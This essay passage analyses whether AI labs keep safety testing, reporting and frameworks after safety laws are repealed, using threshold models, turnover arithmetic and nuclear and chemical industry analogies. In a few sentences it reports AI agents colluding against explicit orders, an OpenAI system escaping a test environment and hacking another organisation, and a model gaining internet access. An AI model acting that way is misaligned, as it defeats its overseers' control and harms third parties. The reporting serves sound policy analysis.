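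A law that makes every large lab run similar tests weakens this sorting, because applicants who care about testing have less reason to prefer one lab to another. The law also creates jobs for people who write frameworks and deal with auditors, and they may later defend the practices. After a repeal, the labs' reputations would probably diverge again, and cautious researchers would gather at the labs that kept testing. Concern across the industry might hardly change while the most careless lab became more careless. For catastrophic risks, this could be worse than a small decline in concern at every lab, because a single lab can cause the harm.

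David Robinson's departure from OpenAI suggests that a law can be in force without producing much conviction about safety. Robinson had led the safety reports for 12 launches when he resigned in October 2026, nine months after SB 53 began requiring safety reports from OpenAI. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he wants AI labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson isn't a neutral witness, since he had just resigned in protest, but few people were better placed to compare the reports with the work behind them.

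Public resignations are a poor measure of how fast labs are losing their concern for safety. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, for varying reasons. Journalists rarely report when a researcher who is worried about safety joins a lab. To tell whether a lab was losing its concern, one would need to compare the people who left with those who stayed and those who joined.

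Pay also affects who leaves. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, and others who share his views may be staying to keep theirs. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when he resigned. Once staff can sell their shares, leaving will cost them less, so a lab could lose worried researchers soon after a repeal for reasons unrelated to it.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He argues that safety work inside the labs isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time. He recommends work like that of LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. Bengio is recruiting for such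 work, so he has an interest in researchers leaving, though he admits that lab staff have far more information and resources than the public.

The Interconnects essay argues for staying at a lab, because making a widely used system somewhat safer does more good than building a perfectly safe one that nobody uses. It adds that each new organisation takes longer to catch up than the last. Researchers who stay, however, have to accept having less influence than before.

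Much depends on who would replace the researchers who leave. If those who care most about safety follow Bengio's advice, their replacements will probably care less. Their departure would also affect colleagues like Owen, the engineer who tests because others do. He could see several researchers like Petra leave in a year and conclude that the people around him no longer care about testing. This risk is greatest just after a repeal, when the law no longer keeps Owen testing.

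Staff who stay, however, may not be able to stop anything. In a Time interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which colleagues had accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. If that is typical, their concern is doing little to hold back the labs, and safety practices would weaken little if these staff left.

Researchers who leave can also attract public attention that they couldn't by staying. According to paddo, Coxon's resignation thread drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. Attention on that scale might help to pass a law or prevent a repeal, but the fiftieth such resignation would attract much less.

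The answer should therefore depend on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of data, so staying meant helping to build more powerful models. Someone who runs the release tests and can refuse to approve a model has a much stronger reason to stay, particularly if no law requires the tests.

### How quickly the staff turn over

Even if nobody leaves in protest, a growing lab soon consists mostly of newcomers. As an illustration, suppose a lab has 1,000 staff on the day of a repeal, its headcount grows by 50% a year, and 15% of its staff leave each year. After one year, 850 of the original staff remain among 1,500 people. After t years, their share is

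(0.85 / 1.5)^t

which is 57% after one year, 32% after two and 18% after three. These rates are invented, but rapid turnover is real. Robinson wrote that three and a half years had made him "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). At the illustrative lab, about 14% of staff would have been there that long.

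At that rate, only about a third of a lab's current staff would have worked there when President Trump revoked Order 14110 almost two years ago. But some of the newcomers may have learned the norm at other labs under the same rule. If half of them had come from such labs, about 66% of the staff two years after the repeal would have worked under the rule.

The effect on the norm depends on who leaves and who replaces them. Suppose 40% of the original staff would keep testing without a law. The table shows the share of all staff who would do so two years later, assuming nobody changes their mind.

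| Yearly departures | If 40% of recruits would keep testing | If 20% of recruits would |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of everyone | 40% | 26% |
| 30% of committed staff, 5% of the rest | 36% | 22% |

Hiring matters more than departures here, because recruits make up two-thirds of the lab by the second year. Halving the share of recruits who are committed lowers the committed share of all staff by 14 percentage points, while doubling the rate at which committed staff quit lowers it by only 4. Departures would matter more at a lab that had stopped growing, where the same change in hiring would leave 34% of staff committed and the same change in departures would leave 30%.

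Headcounts can also mislead, because a few people who control release dates matter more than hundreds of others, and the original staff may train recruits to follow the norm. But the calculation does suggest that a lab wanting to keep a norm after a repeal should worry at least as much about whom it hires as about who leaves.

### When AI agents do more of the research

Headcount becomes a worse guide to who is doing the research as AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do more of it. If agents did 60% of the work at the illustrative lab, the staff who remained from the day of the repeal would be doing about 13% of it after two years. The beliefs of the other people at the lab would also matter less compared with the agents' instructions and training.

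An AI agent instructed to run a safety test before every release could keep running it long after a repeal, since it wouldn't get bored or need to believe in the test. But as with the release tool that keeps Ruth testing, one edit to the instructions could end the practice across the whole lab. By contrast, a manager who wanted a hundred engineers to stop testing would have to tell all of them, and some might object or talk to a journalist.

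Labs also can't assume that agents will follow the instructions. Bengio writes that companies have released agents that collude with one another against explicit orders. People would have to check that the tests had been run, and fewer of them would see the odd results that a curious researcher might once have investigated on her own initiative.

AI agents would also weaken the threat of resignation. An executive has a reason to listen to a worried researcher whose departure would delay the next model by months. If agents could do most of her work, the delay would be shorter and the executive would have less reason to listen. The few people who decide what the agents do would then have the most influence over safety, and a survey of the whole research staff would provide little information about them.

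## Competition between labs once the rule is gone

The few people who set a lab's release dates may sincerely want to test, and still stop after a repeal because their rivals have stopped. A safety law burdens every lab, but it also assures each one that its competitors carry the same burden. If every lab must spend three weeks testing before a launch, the delay does little harm to any of them. After the law ends, each lab has to guess whether the others still test, and a lab that tests alone gives its rivals a three-week head start on every model. Testing could therefore stop at every lab, even if the people running each one would gladly continue as long as the others did.

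### How many defections a norm can survive

A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose a lab keeps a practice as long as

v − d(1 − q) ≥ 0

A safety practice is worth v to a lab, after its costs, when every rival keeps it too. If no rival keeps it, the lab that does loses d to competitors. If a share q of rivals keep it, and the loss is proportional to the share that don't, the practice is worth v − d(1 − q) to the lab. The lab therefore stops once q falls below 1 − v/d.

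If v is 2 and d is 5, that threshold is 0.6. With five labs, each has four rivals. When one lab stops, q for the others drops to 0.75, and the practice is still worth 2 − 5 × 0.25, or 0.75, to each of them. When a second stops, q for the remaining three drops to 0.5 and the practice is worth −0.5 to each, so they stop too. All five are then worse off than if they had all continued, because each has given up a practice worth 2 and gained no advantage over the others.

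With the same numbers, a temporary law could have a lasting effect without changing anyone's mind. If no lab tests, the first to start would be 3 worse off, so none starts. A penalty of 3 or more for skipping the test gets all five labs to test. When the penalty ends, q is 1 and each lab gains 2 by continuing, so the persistence share is 1. If one lab drops out for any reason, the share falls to 0.8. If a second drops out, the other three follow and the share falls to 0. A researcher who measured the share before any lab dropped out would think the norm much sturdier than it is.

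This only works if v is positive. In the fines experiment by Galbiati and colleagues, where about a tenth of the effect survived, players earned more by defecting even when their partner cooperated, so v was negative. Assurance cannot sustain a practice with a negative v. Much of the disagreement over whether labs can regulate themselves is about whether v is positive or negative, and its sign probably differs from one practice to another.

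Real labs also value testing differently. In the next example d is still 5, and the law has just ended.

| Lab | v | Threshold | Share of rivals still testing when it decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | −0.5 | 1.1 | 100% | Stops |
| D | 1 | 0.8 | 75% | Stops |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 50% | Stops |
| B | 3 | 0.4 | 25% | Stops |
| A | 5 | 0 | 0% | Continues |

Four of the five labs stop testing, although only lab E wanted to. If D had valued the test at 1.5 instead of 1, its threshold would have been 0.7, and it would have continued along with A, B and C. Then 80% of labs would have kept testing instead of 20%, although the average value they placed on the test would have risen only from 2.1 to 2.2. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that, similarly, one person can make two nearly identical crowds behave in completely different ways in a riot. A survey of how much labs care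 about safety on average would therefore be a poor forecast of what they do after a repeal.

A lab acts on what it believes q to be, and a repeal can lower that belief before it lowers q. SB 53 makes labs publish their assessments, so each can see what the others did. After a repeal, labs seem likely to stop publishing before they stop testing, because publishing benefits them little. If a lab with a threshold of 0.6 then gives each rival a 55% chance of still testing, it will stop testing, even if all four rivals are continuing. Voluntarily publishing test results would protect the norm by showing rivals that a lab still tests, even if no customer or journalist read the results.

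### What moves the threshold

| Situation | v | d | Threshold | Defections the norm survives, of five labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The test also catches faults, or averts lawsuits, worth 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Half the customers refuse to buy an untested model | 2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Faster progress makes each week of delay twice as costly | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 |

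Liability helps less than the second row suggests if labs fear lawsuits less as rivals drop the test. If that fear adds 1 to v when all rivals test and proportionally less when fewer do, the threshold falls only to 0.5, and once a second lab drops the test, the remaining labs are indifferent between keeping it and dropping it.

Customer demand can lower the threshold, and it can also keep some labs testing after others stop. If cautious buyers such as hospitals leave labs that stop testing for labs that still test, testing becomes more profitable as fewer labs do it. The norm then survives in part of the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes something similar as Anthropic's founding strategy, which was to make AI companies compete on safety. Such competition can work for faults that buyers notice, but a hospital has no particular reason to pay more for a model because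 it would refuse to help a stranger design a virus.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. In the same essay, Amodei warns that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. When models help build their successors, a lab that waits three weeks falls further behind than it would have two years ago. A norm that could once survive one lab abandoning it may no longer do so, even if the same people are in charge and their opinion of the test hasn't changed.

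### Conditions the labs have written down

Labs have said publicly that their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the change to its safeguards, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

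Anthropic's October 2024 policy still contained the commitment to pause that the company later removed, but it allowed the company to lower its required safeguards in similar circumstances. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

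These clauses give a different reason from the one in the threshold model. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that if a rival has already released a model that can help build a weapon, withholding a similar model prevents little further harm. In the formula, v falls as rivals defect, and the lab also loses business. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive a lab is acting on, because both lead it to relax its safeguards at the same moment.

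On paper, OpenAI's clause is easier to trigger than the example above, since one rival is enough, but it also limits how far safeguards can fall. If every lab had the same clause and kept to it, each could relax only to a level somewhat above that of the least careful lab, so the overall decline would depend almost entirely on that lab.

The clauses also weaken the law while it is in force. SB 53 holds a large lab to its own framework, so if the framework lets the lab relax its safeguards when a rival does, the lab can do so without breaking its promises. The law then assures labs about their rivals only as far as the least demanding framework does. xAI's framework is so cursory that it gives other labs little assurance to lose if the law is lifted.

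### Pledges with a penalty behind them

If labs lower their safety standards because their competitors do, an obvious remedy is for them to promise one another not to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by The Anh Han and colleagues, models when such a promise would hold. Two developers race for a prize much larger than their earnings along the way. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions or skips them and works s times as fast. A winner who skipped them loses everything with probability p. Developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

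Both developers do better if both take precautions whenever

p > 1 − 1/s

but caution wins out by itself only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The second condition is stricter because a careless developer competing with a careful one takes the whole prize. If skipping precautions makes work 1.5 times as fast, the two limits on the risk of disaster are 33% and 78%. Between those limits, both developers would prefer that everyone take precautions, but competition leads them to skip them.

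Han and colleagues then let the developers sign a mutual pledge before the race. A sanction slows any developer that signs and then cheats, in their main examples from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer. Over part of the range between the two limits, the strategy that spreads is to sign, take precautions only if the other developer has also signed, and punish cheats. This resembles OpenAI's clause with a penalty added. But when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign and cheat anyway. A weaker sanction from an outside institution also gives weaker results.

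The model's result depends mainly on three assumptions: developers can tell immediately when a partner has cheated, the sanction takes effect during the race, and a disaster harms only the careless developer. The third is plainly false for the dangers that AI safety laws address. If the model counted harm to bystanders, caution would be the better choice over a wider range of risks, and fewer reckless projects would count as worthwhile innovation. The first two assumptions are also generous. A $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation in New York, wouldn't slow a frontier lab, but an order to halt a training run would.

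Labs that want their promises to survive a repeal would need a penalty that doesn't come from the statute, such as a contract that requires any lab that breaks its promise to pay the others.

### Rules that leave products less safe

A partial repeal could do more harm than a complete one. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a general-purpose developer that makes a model and a specialist that adapts it, say for hospitals. Each can make the product safer at a cost, a safer product earns more, and the two firms share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

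In their simplest version, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the firms split evenly, and a firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

| Minimum set by the regulator | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist's finished product only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
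| 1.2 for the developer's model and 2.4 for the finished product | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 regardless, so it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. The minimum was lower than the safety level the two firms had already reached, and imposing it made the product less safe. In the third row, both firms earn more than they did without regulation, because each wanted the other to invest more and the rule commits them both to doing so.

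Laufer and colleagues show that the backfiring occurs in a wide range of settings, as long as the developer would have invested something without a rule and the specialist still makes a profit. It also requires that the developer moves first, that penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule, and that the specialist can make up for what the developer leaves out. The last condition is reasonable for wrong answers about drug doses, but it fails for a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, because a hospital software firm can't fix that for the developer, and other users can reach the same model without going through the hospital.

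The result matters for pre-emption because the discussion draft of June 2026 spared state laws on the use of AI. The draft also put federal duties on developers. If Congress pre-empted state laws in the same way but without those duties, only the specialists would be regulated, as in the second row. Labs might then do less about ordinary faults than they would if Congress had removed every rule.

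### Nuclear operators and chemical firms

Industries have tried to supply the missing assurance themselves, with very different results. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced engineers, some of them on loan from other operators, to inspect and grade every plant about once every two years. It keeps the grades from the public but reports them to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, and the operators' mutual insurer takes them into account.

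*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere would put them all out of business. Even so, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania could ignore pressure from its peers until the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, showed that it was willing to close the plant. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO's renewed criticism then helped to force out the company's top executives.

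The American chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to sign up to codes of practice. For the first decade or so, no outsider checked whether they followed the codes, and the association didn't expel those that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied that period in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using firms' reported releases of toxic chemicals. Members polluted more than non-members in the same line of business and improved more slowly. Dirtier firms may have had more to gain from the programme's good name, and they could benefit from it while doing little.

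In two later studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme, but that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. The threshold model may explain the difference. An explosion kills a firm's own workers and closes its own plant, so a firm gains from preventing one whatever its rivals do, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. The pledge, which carried no penalties, seems to have worked only where firms already had their own reasons to act.

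INPO may have had an easier task than an AI body would. In its early years most operators were local monopolies whose regulators let them pass costs on to customers, so a careful plant didn't lose business to a careless one. In the model, d was close to zero. The US later opened many electricity markets to competition, and about half of its reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not deteriorate at those reactors and improved on some measures. So a safety norm can survive competition. But a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, which gives its owner a daily reason to run it carefully, and the regulator and INPO were both still in place.

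The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, looks much more like early Responsible Care. It publishes guidance and helps members share information about threats, but it doesn't grade their testing or punish them for skipping it. Like the nuclear operators, the labs have a reason to want each other to behave, since a disaster at one could bring severe regulation on the rest. But that shared interest didn't make Peach Bottom's owner listen.

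### The limits proposed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked every frontier lab to accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that such limits are needed to keep people in control. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI wants shared rules partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

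One suggested yardstick is perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A lower figure is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures a few days earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as admitting that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

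Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he offers to collaborate on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss curve "in kind". One lab's disclosure, made at some sacrifice, prompted another's, which is an example of the threshold model working in favor of safety norms.

Kaplan doubts, though, that a limit on loss would work. The main problem is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to write code and solve problems. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, but scores only 137.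 A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan argues that a lab could also cheat by changing its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). And labs that faced a limit on pretraining alone would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. In that case, the danger would grow even though every lab stayed under the limit.

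Another difficulty is that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Outsiders can compare the shapes of two labs' loss curves but not their heights, so no single number could currently bind both companies equally. Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the figures. The auditors may matter more for assurance than the choice of measure, since a lab can't match its rivals' restraint if it can't see it.

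The OpenAI post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Responsible Care had the same gaps, and by Han and colleagues' reasoning a careless lab could sign OpenAI's proposal without giving anything up. It may also be hard to get every lab to sign. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that Altman had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival labs, and that agreement might be difficult. Competitors who agree to hold back their products also risk an antitrust suit, which they wouldn't risk by obeying a statute.

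OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want governments involved. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder. Amodei published five principles for legislation on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. A joint agreement between the labs would look more like INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, if it were backed by such a law.

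This enthusiasm deserves some suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader risks little by slowing down if everybody else has to slow down too. A company also gives up little by praising a law that Congress may never pass.

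A lab's voluntary actions are better evidence. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Better security also protects the company from theft, so the delay is partly in its own interest. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Even allowing for some posturing, the difference is a rough measure of how much longer Anthropic would wait if it knew its rivals had to wait too. If Congress enacted the 60-day wait and later repealed it, and Anthropic went back to 14 days, the company would still look unusually careful,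 but the persistence share would be 0 because none of the wait added by the law would remain.

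## What AI labs did when federal rules were withdrawn

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the first binding federal rule on AI safety. The labs' conduct since then is the most direct evidence of what they do once such a rule is gone, and researchers can compare it with their conduct before the revocation. That comparison is of limited use because the rule was so narrow that most of the labs' safety practices never depended on it.

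Under the order, any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, had to report to the Commerce Department. The reports covered the training, the protection of the model's weights and its safety test results. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and no model released before the revocation clearly exceeded it. The duty began in late January 2024 and lasted about a year. The order did not require labs to publish anything, keep a safety framework or let outsiders test their models.

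| Practice | Before the order (October 2023) | Did the order require it? | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results with the government | Seven companies pledged in July 2023 to share information about risks | Yes, for the largest models | Continued under voluntary agreements, which three more labs signed in May 2026 |
| Publishing a safety report at release | OpenAI did so for GPT-4 in March 2023 | No | Some reports late or missing in 2025; California required them from January 2026 |
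| Keeping a safety framework | Anthropic published the first in September 2023 | No | Twelve companies had one by 2025, but some weakened theirs |
| Outside testing | The nonprofit now called METR tested GPT-4 before its release | No | Grew, mostly out of public view |

For the three practices that the order didn't require, "during minus before" is about zero, so the persistence share is meaningless. A decline in these practices after January 2025 could still be a response to the revocation, if labs had been behaving well to impress a government that seemed likely to regulate further, but it couldn't be the fading of a habit that the order had created.

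### Where the companies stood in December 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, give the fullest account of how AI companies behaved just before the revocation. They scored the 16 companies that had signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, most of them in 2023. Using the exact wording of the pledges, they split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models or limits which staff can access the weights. A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed it had kept its promise.

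The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their weights, since the details could help thieves. The 17% therefore probably understates what companies do. A low score for public reporting is stronger evidence that companies aren't doing it, because it can't be done in secret.

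The evidence ends on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the revocation, so these scores are a baseline and can't show any effect of lifting the order. Somebody could compare them with new scores by applying the same 30 indicators to the same companies today. Wang and colleagues found it hard even to tell whether the pledges had changed anything, because companies rarely explained what they would have done without them.

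The pledges survived the revocation, but companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A lab could argue that California's SB 53 now covers public reporting and has therefore ended its pledge to report. If Congress then pre-empted SB 53, the lab would have neither a legal duty nor a pledge to report, leaving it with fewer commitments than before the law passed. It is debatable whether a state law counts as the kind of regulation the companies meant.

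### Late and missing safety reports

Public safety reporting worsened in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short summary of the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, telling TechCrunch that it didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but didn't publish a model card until August. All three releases came after the revocation and before the EU's duties began, when no binding federal or EU rule was in force.

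Labs were publishing safety reports late before the order was revoked, so the revocation alone does not explain the delays. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, while the order was in force, but did not publish its safety report until August, a much longer delay than Google's.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models' data, computing power, testing and use. It seems to offer a clearer result because its three editions happen to fall before, during and after the order.

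| Edition | Order 14110 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Not yet signed | 37 |
| May 2024 | In force | 58 |
| December 2025 | Revoked | 40 |

These figures give a persistence share of (40 − 37)/(58 − 37), or about 0.14. This is close to the 0.11 from the fines experiment by Galbiati and colleagues, but only by coincidence, because the order required none of the disclosures that the index counts. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the scoring process, because the researchers asked developers for evidence and each disclosed, on average, about 17 previously unpublished items. In 2025 the researchers changed the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Some of the fall is probably real, but measuring it would require asking the same companies the same questions each time.

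### Frameworks spread and then loosened

Safety frameworks became more common just after the revocation. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each published one, or a draft of one, in February 2025. At an international summit in Seoul the previous May, they had agreed with other governments to do so by a second summit, held in Paris that February. The companies still met this deadline after the change of president.

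AI companies' safety frameworks promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did.

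Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their safety commitments weaker or vaguer from one version to the next without clearly justifying the change. Unless a company lists and explains its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Two revisions from the spring of 2025 show the difficulty. OpenAI stopped tracking models' ability to persuade people as a risk under its framework, and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules. Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, shortly before it released a model to which the standard applied. Each change reduced the company's obligations under its own policy, though either might be reasonable.

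Anthropic went much further in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped its original commitment to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also said the political climate had moved towards competitiveness, with little sign of federal safety rules. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promised regular public reports on risk.

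The first reason is an example of the threshold model, since a pause puts a lab at a greater disadvantage when rivals don't join in. The third is the closest any lab has come to naming the lack of regulation as a reason to weaken a safety commitment. Order 14110 had never required a pause, so Anthropic wasn't abandoning a practice that the order had created. The company had hoped that its policy would become a model for laws, and it gave up part of the policy when the laws didn't come. Labs may therefore respond as much to their expectations of future rules as to the withdrawal of existing ones.

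New regulation may also have led labs to loosen their frameworks. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic changed its policy. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a lab violates its own framework, so precise promises now carry more legal risk than vague ones. Stelling and colleagues found many vague promises, such as promises to "consider" pausing. Anthropic didn't cite this risk as a reason for its change, and SB 53 also requires labs to publish a justification for any material change, which should help outsiders notice when a lab weakens its commitments. Still, a lab that weakened its framework after 2025 may have been reacting to a new rule rather than to the withdrawal of an old one.

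Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model, even though it had already deleted its promise to pause. A lab can still do roughly what it promised after dropping a commitment, and it can also ignore a commitment that remains in place.

### Government testing without a law

Federal testing of AI models grew after the revocation. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department, test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Biden's order led to the institute's creation, and that people expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI when Trump took office. The new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports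 that the centre renegotiated the two agreements to suit Trump's priorities.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that labs often handed over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This went further than the order, which only required labs to report the results of their own tests.

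So a lab can keep cooperating with the government for well over a year without a legal requirement. But this is weak evidence that the order created a habit, because the two original agreements were voluntary from the start and the other three labs signed more than fifteen months after the order was withdrawn. Labs also benefit from cooperating. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that only a government can properly measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. In the terms of the threshold model, cooperation benefits a lab whatever its rivals do.

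The centre's testing work has survived better than its openness or independence. Gold reports that the White House had the centre delete the announcement of the May agreements within days. In June officials told it to pause public reports on its reviews of models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the commerce secretary in August that the centre was no longer publishing its results. In the autumn the government renamed the centre again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and PBS NewsHour's *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to that office informally.

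These changes make the labs' record harder to judge. A lab may be showing the government more than it did in 2024 while the public sees less, and in that case the secrecy is the government's choice. A researcher who counted only published evaluations would wrongly conclude that the labs had stopped cooperating. The arrangement is also fragile. The centre has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, which makes it far smaller than its British counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, so a president could end the testing as easily as Trump ended the order.

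Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models, but the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until the US has reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A foreign government's testing can keep a safety practice going after a repeal at home only if the home government lets the labs take part.

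### Restraint that no federal rule required

Labs also made several sacrifices in 2026 that no federal rule required. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The decision came before both the June order and the Commerce Department's export controls, so the company wasn't obeying a federal instruction.

OpenAI interrupted its own work twice, although it couldn't count on its rivals to stop as well. In July it disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and hacked into another organisation, and in August it said it would halt some training to make internal changes. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November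 2026).

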